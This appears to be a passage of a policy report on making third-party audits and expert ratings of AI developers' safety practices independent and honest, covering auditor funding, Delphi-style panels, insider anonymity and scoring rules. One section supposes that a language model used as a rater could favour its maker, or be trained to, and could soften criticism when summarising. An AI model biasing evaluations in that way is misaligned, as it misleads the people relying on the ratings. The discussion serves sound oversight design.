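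The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Legislators have since amended the bill. Any such scheme needs a rule about who picks the certifier, because certifiers competing for developers' business may try to win it by being lenient.

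Federal legislation might go further. DLA Piper cites the "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft from two federal legislators, as evidence that independent audits are under consideration elsewhere.

Other arrangements depend on companies' promises. The accord that several technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers external auditors, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary, so a company could replace an auditor whose findings it disliked without breaking any law. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI negotiated its agreements with four organisations itself, so even if those organisations see far more than before, they may still have to consider whether OpenAI will renew their agreements.

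### What companies say about their evaluators

For the 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute refined its survey to ask about evaluators' independence. Companies had to name the outside organisations that tested their best model before release and say whether each had financial ties to the company, governance ties such as a board seat, or a material commercial dependence on it.

| Company | Outside testers it named | What it said about their independence |
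|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The US and UK government AI institutes, METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | No financial ties or commercial dependence for the two government institutes and METR. No governance ties for those three, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | It pays evaluators, checks their independence, and does not make payment depend on their conclusions |
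| Meta | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | No published answer |
| Anthropic | The UK institute, with links to documents on its other testing | No published answer |
| Z.ai | None | Not applicable |

OpenAI gave the most specific answer. It did not include Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular among the evaluators without financial ties or commercial dependence, which suggests that each has at least one of the two. It did not classify Gray Swan or FAR.AI. It also gives every outside assessor free credits for using its models, but doesn't consider the credits a financial incentive because the assessors mainly use them for the tests.

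Google DeepMind's answer doesn't say how much any of its evaluators depends on its money. The survey asked for organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company, but Meta listed Scale AI, in which it bought a 49% stake in 2025. A future survey could ask what share of each evaluator's income comes from the company, since a client that supplies 2% of a firm's revenue has much less influence than one that supplies 60%.

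The companies also control much of what evaluators can publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what appears in their own model documentation. Outside testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing, while Anthropic lets them publish after a review in which it may remove material. METR, however, published its findings on one OpenAI model and stated that the company's review had not led it to change any of them.

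### Bringing the Gujarat measures to AI

*A central pool* needs someone to hold the money and assign the auditors. A government agency could collect a levy from developers. California's will already have a register of auditors, but it would need new powers to appoint them and staff who can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. An industry association might have the expertise, but the audited companies would probably control it. A foundation would be more independent of the companies, though it may have a cause of its own. Whoever runs the pool should have no say in the reports' conclusions.

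The pool must also pay for the checks. Suppose nine developers each contribute $3 million a year, or $27 million in total. Nine audits at $2.4 million each would cost $21.6 million, leaving $5.4 million, or 20% of the pool, to repeat some of the work. If the fee were too low, auditors could make a profit only by leaving tests out, as happened in Gujarat.

*Random assignment* is harder when there are few auditors to choose from. Apollo appears on three of the companies' lists, and Irregular and SecureBio on two. According to OpenAI, METR chose not to test its GPT-5.5 model directly because METR had limited capacity and a larger joint project was already under way. Suppose six firms could in principle audit Alder, but two recently worked for it and another has no biologists. That leaves three firms to draw from, and Alder may know all of them well. A firm that audits several developers also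 has to consider how a harsh report on one will look to the others.

Auditors need time to learn a developer's systems, so drawing a new auditor every year would waste much of that work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. A single three-year term that Alder cannot renew would give the auditor time to learn without giving it a reason to please Alder in the hope of a fourth year. Training new auditors would also help, because otherwise the same few firms will keep being drawn.

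*Repeat checks* are simple for some claims. A second auditor can use the access records to recount how many days of access outside testers had. Repeating a test of the model itself is harder. Suppose the first team reports that Alder's model gave useful help on 4 of 100 questions about biological weapons. A second team would need the same version of the model, with the same tools and safety filters. It would ask the same questions without knowing the first result, and have different specialists grade the answers.

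Even an honest repeat of a test could give a different number, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the true rate of dangerous answers is 4%, the rate measured from 100 independent answers will typically be off by about 2 percentage points by chance. A second result of 7% would therefore mean little, but 20% would need explaining. The first team might have misreported its findings, or it might have been less skilled at getting dangerous answers out of the model. The checkers should therefore repeat the original test and also try methods of their own.

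Developers would have to preserve the version the first team tested. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to one model between testing and release. It also said it keeps no record of what external evaluators ask its models. This protects the evaluators' methods, but it means others can check their work only if the evaluators keep their own records.

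With only nine developers, rechecking 20% of the audits would cover about two a year, so a dishonest auditor could reasonably hope to avoid detection. Repeating 20% of the tests within every audit would be better. If an auditor has falsified 10 of 100 results, a random sample of 20 will include at least one falsified result about 90% of the time.

*Pay for accuracy* requires a reliable repeat check. In Gujarat the bonus rewarded agreement with the second measurement, which was reasonable for smoke and waste water. An AI auditor paid on the same terms might avoid an unusual test that reveals a real danger, because the checkers would probably not find the same danger. The bonus should cover only results that a second team can reproduce by a stated method, and the auditor should be able to report other findings without losing money. Scoring rules are a more general way to pay for honest probabilities.

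None of these measures guarantees access, which may matter more to an evaluator than the fee. OpenAI lists METR as having no financial tie to it, but METR still needs the company's cooperation to study a model before release. Developers also decide how much access to give. In the survey, two companies reported that the longest continuous access any evaluator had was between two and three weeks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all capped the number of queries evaluators could make. In Illinois, auditors will have a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but the developer may stop them from copying documents or restrict their note-taking. Before an auditor is chosen, the pool's contract should therefore list the systems, records and staff that the auditor can use. The auditor should publish every refusal of access.

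An organiser with no legal powers could still ask Alder to pay the fee in advance and accept an auditor drawn at random from a published list. Alder could object to a firm that works for a competitor, as long as it gave the reason publicly. If Alder insists on its own auditor, the organiser can pay a second team to repeat a random part of the work. In the earlier example, Alder's paid auditors gave its testing an average of 70. If independent teams repeatedly scored the same evidence at about 60, the fee would plausibly explain the difference. A single repeat would not be enough, because the second team might just mark more harshly.

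## Collecting ratings without pressure or herding

Suppose twelve people meet on a video call to rate Alder's testing. A senior auditor speaks first and says 85. A junior engineer had 60 in mind, but the auditor may interview him for his next job, so he says 75. He still believes 60 but has given in to *pressure*. Another rater has read less of the evidence, assumes the auditor knows best and says 80. She is *herding*, which means copying other raters instead of adding what she knows.

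Herding can make a panel look more certain while its average becomes less accurate. Suppose each of the twelve raters, answering alone, would typically be wrong by 15 points, and their errors are independent. The typical error of their average is then 15 / √12 ≈ 4.3 points. If the other eleven all move halfway towards the first speaker, her opinion makes up more than half of the average, and the typical error rises to 8.4 points, about the same as for three people answering independently. But the twelve scores are now closer together, so readers may think that the raters found the evidence clear.

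### The order of work

An organiser can prevent much of this by having raters commit to an answer before they hear anyone else's. Everyone starts with the same evidence file, which contains Alder's documents, the auditor's findings, users' complaints and any private evidence raters are free to share. Alder and its critics can both point out what is missing. The file should leave out other organisations' ratings of Alder, because a published C+ could pull every score towards it.

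Each rater then answers the questions alone and gives reasons, with references to the file where possible. The organiser sends all the answers and reasons back to the panel without names. A chart of the individual scores is better than an average, which can hide disagreement.

It is harder to decide whether the feedback should show which group each answer came from. Knowing that a comment came from an Alder employee helps others judge a first-hand report, but it also gives them an excuse to dismiss it. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes an experiment in which people gave less weight to advice from a low-status source, but no extra weight to advice from a high-status one. Members of affected groups may have their advice discounted in this way on a panel full of engineers. A reasonable compromise is to include how the rater knows something, such as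 "I watched this test" or "I read the summary", and leave out the job title.

The panel next discusses the questions where the answers differ most. The facilitator should ask for evidence and keep people from defending their scores. For instance, someone might explain that the model was offline for one of the outside testers' three weeks. Any new information goes into the file so everyone can use it.

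Finally, each rater answers again in private. The organiser keeps both sets of answers and asks anyone who changed their rating to say why. An engineer who drops from 80 to 70 because of the lost week has learned something, but if his only reason is that most people were lower, he is probably herding. If the second answers to the seed questions are no more accurate than the first, the discussion may have produced agreement without adding knowledge, and the organiser should be wary of using the second ratings.

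### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield method

Three established methods use most of these steps but differ in how the raters communicate and who produces the final number.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. Raters answer in writing without meeting, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their answers over two or more rounds. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, describes weaker social pressure as a major advantage over other group methods. The usual drawback is the time required, typically three to four months for three rounds.

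The *IDEA protocol* ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a conversation. Raters make private estimates, discuss the anonymous results and then make private estimates again, which the organiser combines by a fixed rule, so the raters don't have to agree. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) explains how to run it. The protocol is popular in ecology, where people often have to make decisions with incomplete data (Hemming and Burgman, 2018, *Who to Trust?*).

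Statisticians at the University of Sheffield developed the *Sheffield method*, which also begins with private judgements but ends with a facilitated meeting where the raters must settle on one answer. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

| Method | Do raters talk to each other? | Who produces the final number? | When it suits a panel with opposed interests | Main weakness |
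|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Only through anonymous written feedback | The organiser, from private answers | Some raters fear being identified, or one side has power over the other | Raters can ignore an awkward argument |
| IDEA | Yes, between two private rounds | The organiser, from private answers | Raters have different evidence and can safely talk | Raters may recognise or pressure one another |
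| Sheffield | Yes, until they agree | The group | Only for a technical question on which nobody has much at stake | The answer may be a bargain |

A consensus meeting is a poor way to rate Alder. If the insiders begin at 80, the affected groups at 35, and the meeting settles on 58, the members may have weighed the evidence carefully or just split the difference. A stubborn member can also hold out until the others give way. An organiser could usefully borrow the idea of the impartial observer for any of the three methods, but it probably won't remove bias. Moore and colleagues' agents had a reason to give an impartial valuation and still favoured their own side.

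IDEA is better when the raters can talk freely. Alaga and colleagues propose a similar process for their grading rubric. They call it a Delphi study, and it lets graders revise their grades after a workshop. If Alder's junior staff would be afraid to speak in such a workshop, they can comment in writing while the other raters talk.

A large panel should hold several separate discussions. For example, ecologists who used IDEA to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups. If randomly assigned groups read the same file and reach very different answers, their discussions may be responsible. Agreement within one group is weak evidence of accuracy. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that when two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the same set of probabilities in a 2025 study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, their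 averages differed by 16.6 percentage points.

### A Delphi study with 272 AI experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method in late 2025 to have 272 experts from 37 countries rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts didn't rate any company's safety practices, but the study is a useful test of how far anonymity protects a result from the raters' interests.

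Experts gave ratings in three rounds, in September, October and November. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. To estimate how severe the harm from a risk would be by 2030, each expert divided 100 points among five levels. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, the written reasons for them, and AI-generated summaries of those reasons, all without names.

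On average, the experts put the chance of dangerous AI capabilities causing a catastrophe at 21.5% if organisations added no further safeguards, and at 12% if they took practical, cost-effective measures. They considered developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as regulators, the most responsible for reducing the risks. MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says the researchers will next use public documents to examine whether influential developers are responding in proportion to the risks. That will be closer to a rating of companies, but it will still be limited by what the companies disclose.

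Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so their results don't show whether the feedback changed anyone's mind. Any change would also be hard to interpret. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged, and 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If eight of ten raters say 70 and two say 30, the average rises from 62 to 70 when those two leave, even though nobody has changed their mind. An organiser should measure change only among people who answered both times.

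The study doesn't compare experts by employer either, and it included too few company staff to show much about them. Of the 227 experts who gave their type of organisation, nine worked for a frontier AI company. If they were spread evenly, there would be between one and six of them for each risk. The researchers have published their data, so others can look for differences between larger groups, such as universities and government, if those groups can be identified in the data.

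The five core researchers declared no competing interests. They acknowledged that some panellists who became co-authors may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. However, they argued that collecting answers anonymously and reporting only totals limited the influence of individual interests.

Anonymity protects a rater who would be honest if nobody were watching, but it does not change the answer of an Alder shareholder who wants the published average to be high, or of an engineer who has come to believe an inflated score. If 100 people each add 15 points, their average is also 15 points too high. Reporting only the overall result can hide this bias, because readers can't see whether people with a particular interest answered differently. Alder's raters should be anonymous to the company and to each other, but their declared interests should stay attached to their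 coded answers.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two co-authors work for the bank. The researchers say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. A bank has no obvious reason to want one AI risk ranked above another, so this is a fairly mild concern. The concern would be serious if Alder paid for its own assessment and reviewed the design, because it might get a better rating by removing an awkward question, without influencing the answers.

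### How far argument moves opposed groups

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree look together for evidence that would settle the matter. In science, this usually means that opposing researchers design a decisive test together, as *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran an eight-week project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, and eleven "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls,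 and looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its forecast, which was still about 167 times the skeptics' at the end. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments made during the project, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much their forecasts would have changed anyway.

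Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. Disagreement about the near future does not seem to explain it either, because the institute estimated that the answer to one of the best near-term questions they found would close the gap by only about 5% on average. The groups had different starting assumptions, such as whether the world usually changes slowly. They agreed more about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

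The participants' interests may also have contributed to the gap. One reader of the summary argued that the stakes were unequal, because people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. But superforecasters also have a reputation to protect. The organisers chose participants for their strong disagreement, which may have widened the gap. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had referred some of the concerned experts.

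More recent evidence suggests that experts do change their estimates when the question is narrower. In a 2025 study by Steve Barrett and colleagues, experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers, then revised their answers after seeing the panel's estimates. Disagreement fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55 on the measure of spread that Lorenz and Fritz use. That may reflect learning, herding or both. The result is also hard to compare with that of the 2023 project, whose organisers had deliberately recruited two opposed camps.

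For Alder, discussion will probably help most with questions such as how many days the outside testers had, and less with a broad judgement about whether the company is safe. If the insiders and affected groups still disagree widely once each can state the other's case fairly, more meetings are unlikely to help, and pressing for agreement would mainly favour whoever can keep arguing longest.

### Protecting insiders

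Private ratings do little to protect an Alder employee if the survey arrives at his work address, runs on his work laptop and asks for his team and years of service, because the company may be able to identify him without seeing his name.

An intermediary can reduce this risk. A university or law firm, for example, could recruit the staff, check that they work at Alder and give each a code number. The organiser would receive the codes and answers but never the names. The organiser needs the codes to match each person's first and second ratings, declared interests and answers to seed questions. The intermediary should not promise more secrecy than it can deliver, and it should delete the list of names as soon as the work allows, since a court may be able to demand any records it still holds.

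Written reasons are more likely than scores to reveal who a rater is. For example, "I told the head of testing in March that we needed another week" identifies its author to at least the head of testing. The intermediary can shorten this to "A staff member asked for more time", then ask the author whether the new wording is accurate and safe.

Organisers also commonly set a minimum group size, such as five people, for publishing an average. With only two raters in a group, each could work out the other's score from the average. With a minimum of five, organisers couldn't publish separate group averages for a panel with three people from each group, even if the panel were well balanced.

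Setting a minimum number of raters may not keep individual scores private if the organiser publishes more than once. Suppose six insiders average 80 in one report. One leaves, and the other five average 84 in the next without changing their scores. Anyone who knows who left can calculate that person's score as 6 × 80 − 5 × 84 = 60. A minimum also doesn't protect raters who all agree. If six insiders all give Alder a 20 and the organiser publishes the range, Alder knows each person's score.

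#### Randomised response

Some questions are too dangerous for staff to answer even through an intermediary. *Randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets an organiser estimate how many people would truthfully answer yes without learning any one person's true answer.

Suppose 150 Alder employees answer the question "Have you seen a manager cut a safety test short to meet a launch date?" Each first rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say yes, anyone who rolls a 6 must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. An employee who says yes can therefore always claim to have rolled a 1.

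If π is the true share of employees who have seen this happen, the expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (4/6)π. Suppose 30% of the staff, or 45 people, say yes. Then

π = (0.30 − 1/6) / (4/6) = 0.20

The estimate is therefore 20%. Counting people gives the same result. About 25 of the 150 will roll a 1 and have to say yes, which leaves 20 yes answers among the roughly 100 people who answer truthfully.

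The price is precision. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 150) / (4/6) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

If all 150 employees had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been √(0.20 × 0.80 / 150), or 3.3 percentage points. With the die, the 95% confidence interval for 150 employees runs from about 9% to 31%, and the organiser would need about 440 employees to match the precision of the direct question.

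But staff may not answer a direct question honestly. If half of the 30 employees who have seen a test cut short deny it, the direct survey gives 10%, and a larger sample would not correct the error. In this example, randomised response is more accurate if more than about a quarter of those 30 would lie.

This protection is only partial. Of the 45 people who say yes, about 25 have seen a test cut short: the 20 who answered truthfully and about five who rolled a 1 but could truthfully have said yes. A manager who sees one person's yes could therefore raise the estimated probability that this person has seen a test cut short from 20% to about 56%, so the organiser should still keep individual answers secret. Forcing more answers would protect staff better but increase the standard error further.

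The method also depends on people following the die. An employee who has seen nothing wrong may refuse to accuse Alder just because he rolled a 1. If ten of the 25 people who roll a 1 say no, the number of yes answers falls to 35, and the estimate drops from 20% to 10%. The organiser should explain the reason for the rule and first try the method on a harmless question with a known answer.

Randomised response is best for counting how many staff have seen something. It is a poor way to collect a panel member's ratings, because the organiser cannot tell which answers are real and so cannot measure that person's accuracy.

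### Language models as panel members

Language models have no jobs at risk, and a panel of them can finish a Delphi round in minutes. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, which tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, had already claimed that the combined forecasts of several models rival those of a human crowd. Lorenz and Fritz went further by having models play both the experts and the mediator. Each "expert" was the same model with a different invented background, such as a malware researcher or a compliance officer.

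To test accuracy, they asked the models to predict how well AI agents had performed on three sets of hacking and security tasks. They hid one result at a time and supplied the others. Across the three sets, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real results, and average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. A third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on one set.

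These numbers are impressive, but they don't show whether the Delphi process works, because each estimate was the average of a single round from five invented experts. They also come from a task with a published score for every agent. And a model, like the loyal engineer in the earlier example, could rank developers correctly and still score them all too high.

The models relied heavily on names. When agents and benchmarks were both anonymous, the correlations on two of the three task sets were −0.22 and −0.40. They rose to 0.97 and 0.92 with full information, and most of the gain came from naming the agents. In a company rating, hiding Alder's name might remove useful knowledge, but revealing it could produce the halo effect that Berg and colleagues found among human raters.

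Comparisons with human experts gave mixed results. On the probabilities from Murray's study, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human panels by an average of 5 points, much less than the panels differed from each other. In a study of sea-level rise, both models' middle estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts'. The models' estimates were usually closest to people's on questions near known figures and furthest from them on long-range questions.

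Five invented experts also add much less information than five independent raters. In the ransomware study, estimates from invented experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and by only 0.5 after one round of feedback. When the same invented expert ran on two different models, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. An organiser who wants a second opinion should therefore use another company's model, since giving the same one a new biography adds little. The models' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set.

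A model used to rate AI developers might also favour its own maker because of what it learned in training, and a company that knew about the rating could train it to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai made four of the five models in these tests, and the Future of Life Institute rates all four companies. Lorenz and Fritz did not test whether the models favoured their makers.

An organiser could test whether a company's AI model favours that company when rating developers. Suppose Alder's model gives Alder 75, while other companies' models give it an average of 65. If Alder's model also scores every other developer 6 points higher than those models do, 6 of the 10 points are general leniency, and the remaining 4 may be favouritism. The organiser can then put another company's name on the same evidence and see whether the score changes, although the model may recognise Alder from the details.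 A result that shows no favouritism would apply only to the version tested, because the company can change the model the following week.

Confidentiality is a more immediate concern. If the organiser sends staff comments to a model that Alder hosts, Alder may receive the evidence the intermediary was supposed to protect. Running an open-weight model on the organiser's own computers avoids this. The same care is necessary when a model only summarises comments, as in the study of 272 experts, because a summary that softens criticism could influence every rater in the next round.

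For now, language models are more useful for checking the questions than for rating Alder. When Lorenz and Fritz's models gave oddly low ransom estimates, their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays, although the question was only about victims who paid. Clearer wording removed most of the discrepancy. Running a draft questionnaire through several models could reveal such ambiguities before the human panel sees it. If the organiser also collects scores from the models, it should report them separately from the human ratings and name each model's maker.

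## Rewarding honest answers

Anonymity makes it safer for an engineer at Alder to answer honestly, but a colleague who owns shares in the company still has a reason to exaggerate how good its safety practices are. An organiser can counter this by paying raters for accuracy. This works best when someone will later find out whether the colleague was right, and when the payment is large compared with what he gains if Alder is rated well.

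### Why the quadratic rule works

Suppose the organiser asks whether Alder will finish its biological-weapons tests before its next release. A rater believes that the probability is *p* and reports *r*. The outcome *x* is 1 if Alder finishes in time and 0 if it does not, and the organiser pays

*b*(1 − (*x* − *r*)²)

The most the rater can earn from the question is *b*, and (*x* − *r*)² is the squared error from the Brier score. The rater expects *x* to be 1 with probability *p*, so the expected payment is

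*b*[1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*²] = *b*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²]

The report appears only in the last term, which reduces the payment unless *r* = *p*. The rater therefore does best by reporting what she believes. If *b* is $250 and she believes 50%, she earns $187.50 on average by reporting 50% and $177.50 by reporting 70%.

A simpler payment, based on the plain error instead of its square, would reward exaggeration. If the organiser paid *b* times (1 − |*x* − *r*|), a rater whose honest estimate was 60% would expect $130 for saying so and $150 for saying 100%.

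*A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) gives the quadratic rule for any number of outcomes. The score is twice the probability the rater gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. With two outcomes this comes to 1 − 2(*x* − *r*)², which creates the same incentive. Carvalho and Larson also note that the expected score falls steadily as the report moves away from the rater's belief, so a large lie always lowers it more than a small one.

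The rule also rewards knowledge. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states the general result that, under a proper scoring rule, a person with more information expects a higher score than someone who starts from the same assumptions but knows less. A newcomer who answers 50% gets $187.50 whatever happens, while someone who has seen the finished test records can expect close to $250.

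The result assumes that raters care only about their average payment. A rater who dislikes risk may shift their forecast towards 50% to make the payment more certain. The organiser can reduce this problem by using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.75 gives a 75% chance of $250. Paying only the most accurate rater would undermine the incentive to answer honestly, because a lucky extreme forecast is more likely to win than a sensible moderate one.

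### When the report itself is worth money

Now suppose that the rater also gains *k* × *r* from the report itself, whatever Alder does. The expected total is

*b*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²] + *kr*

Raising *r* slightly adds *k* and costs 2*b*(*r* − *p*) per unit. The two are equal when

*r* = *p* + *k*/(2*b*)

With *p* = 0.5, *k* = $100 and *b* = $250, the best report is 0.5 + 100/500 = 0.7. Each percentage point of exaggeration earns the rater $1. The first costs 2.5 cents in expected accuracy pay, and the cost rises with each point, reaching almost $1 for the twentieth. So a proper scoring rule limits how far a rater with an outside interest can profitably exaggerate, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

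To hold the distortion to 0.05, the organiser needs *b* = 100 / (2 × 0.05) = $1,000. A rater who thinks the probability is 50% would then expect about $750 per question, so 12 raters answering 40 questions could cost $360,000. The organiser could subtract $750 from every payment without changing the incentive, but a rater who said 90% and was wrong would then owe $560, and few engineers would agree to that.

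Reducing *k* may be cheaper. Suppose an employee's shares would gain $48,000 if Alder's published score rose from 0 to 100, and the score is a plain average of 12 raters' answers to 40 questions. Each of his answers makes up 1/480 of the score, so *k* = $48,000 / 480 = $100. If he were the only rater, *k* would be $1,200 and the organiser would need to offer $12,000 per question. A larger panel therefore weakens each shareholder's reason to exaggerate, but it does nothing about rewards that depend on a rater's own answer, such as a manager's approval, which the organiser can address by keeping the answers private.

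Carvalho and Larson mention reputation as another motive. Forecasters with a reputation to protect may stay close to the expected consensus, and those who want to build one may exaggerate what they think the consensus will miss. The formula covers these motives only if the organiser can put a monetary value on them.

### Compensating an expert who cares about the decision

An organiser who knows *k* could subtract *k* × *r* from the payment. This cancels the outside gain, so the rater again does best by answering honestly. If the organiser's estimate of *k* is wrong, the remaining distortion is the error divided by 2*b*. If *b* is $250 and *k* is between $80 and $120, subtracting $100 × *r* leaves a distortion of at most 20/500 = 0.04. Achieving this by raising *b* alone could take $1,500 per question.

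In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) works out the general theory for an expert who cares about the decision that follows from a forecast. His example is a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the weekend. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and will otherwise rent a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative. An ordinary scoring rule pays the forecaster for accuracy but doesn't account for his interest in the hall.

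Decisions that depend on a cutoff are more vulnerable to lying than a published number, because a small lie can change the outcome. Suppose the organiser gives Alder a "pass" if an engineer forecasts at least a 60% chance that Alder will finish its tests, and a "warning" if not. A pass is worth $200 to the engineer. If she believes the chance is 50%, reporting 60% costs her 250 × 0.1² = $2.50 in accuracy pay and gains her $200.

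Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, which takes an ordinary proper score and subtracts whatever the expert gains from the decision. He proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. In the example, the organiser subtracts $200 after a pass and nothing after a warning, so the engineer can no longer gain by changing the decision.

The engineer might refuse to take part on those terms. If she believes 60%, she expects $190 for accuracy and loses $200, so an honest forecast would cost her $10. An extra fixed payment of $10 would ensure what Boutilier calls *weak participation*, where honest experts never expect a negative payment. *Strong participation* is more demanding and requires an extra $12.50. The engineer would then do no better by staying silent, even if she thought Alder would get a pass anyway. With that addition, she expects $10 if she honestly believes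 70% and $200 if she honestly believes 50%.

Those figures are fair once we include the $200 she gains from a pass, but they would look bad in a newspaper. Alder could say that the organiser pays its staff 20 times as much for bad news. An organiser who used such a rule would have to publish it, and the reason for it, in advance.

The engineer doesn't need to know the 60% threshold. The organiser can promise to subtract from her reward whatever she gains from the eventual decision, and she only needs to be able to check afterwards what was decided. Keeping the threshold secret without compensating her would make lying less attractive, but Boutilier shows that it would not remove the incentive to lie.

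The main obstacle is that the organiser must know what each decision is worth to the rater. If the organiser subtracts $300 for a pass that is worth only $200 to the rater, she gains $100 by lying to produce a warning, so the correction creates the opposite bias. Asking her for the figure isn't reliable, because her answer affects her pay.

Boutilier also considers the case where the organiser knows the expert's interest only roughly. If the organiser knows each gain to within a range of width δ, the most an expert can gain by lying is 2δ, or δ if the organiser always uses the same point in each range, such as the bottom. Under the quadratic rule, a lie of size *d* lowers the expert's expected payment by *bd*², so when the organiser uses a fixed point, the expert will not shift her report by more than √(δ/*b*). Suppose a pass is worth between $195 and $205 and the organiser subtracts $195.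 If the true value is $205, a pass still offers the engineer $10, so even this narrow range leaves room for an exaggeration of up to √(10/250) = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

However, such a lie benefits the rater only if it changes the decision, so it matters only near the threshold. Boutilier argues that this limits the damage, because a decision-maker at the threshold is almost indifferent between the two choices. This is less reassuring if a company that deserves 41% can get a pass that requires 60%. Boutilier suggests making the accuracy payment steeper near the thresholds where a wrong decision would do most harm. A simpler measure for AI ratings is to publish the probability instead of a pass or a warning, so that a small lie can't have a large effect.

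These results are mathematical and assume that experts know their own beliefs and report whatever pays best. Compensation can't correct an inflated number that an engineer sincerely believes, as Moore and colleagues' agents apparently believed theirs.

### Paying for correct answers about politics

Political surveys offer better evidence of how much people change their answers when they are paid to be accurate. American Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts such as the unemployment rate, with each side giving answers that favor its own party. If they know the right answer and are only showing support for their party, a small payment might persuade them to give it.

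*You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) tested this in two nationally representative surveys while George W. Bush was president. In 2004, 618 people answered five questions about topics such as unemployment, federal debt and health insurance. A random group earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people answered five similar questions. Some earned $2 for each correct answer, others only read an appeal saying that accuracy was "really important", and the rest got neither. Time limits made it harder to look up the answers.

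The researchers measured bias as the share of answers that were wrong in the direction that suited the person's party, minus the share that were wrong in the other direction. This analysis excluded independents.

| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in their own party's favour | 39.6% | 34.8% |
| Correct | 32.3% | 36.5% |
| Wrong in the other direction | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| Bias | 11.5 points | 6.1 points |

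Payment cut the bias by almost half. In 2008 alone, bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.8 with payment and to 3.4 with a simple appeal to be accurate, so the appeal seemed to work as well as money. But the estimates are imprecise. The combined fall of 5.4 points has a standard error of 2.6, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 10.5 points. The separate results for 2008 would narrowly miss statistical significance on the usual two-sided test.

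Without incentives, people who knew more about politics were more biased, but this link disappeared with payment or an appeal. The best-informed insiders may therefore improve most. When Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the questions, the effect of the incentives fell by about half, although the difference could be due to chance. An organiser should probably ask how many days the outside testers had, without mentioning Alder's chief executive or a public row about the tests.

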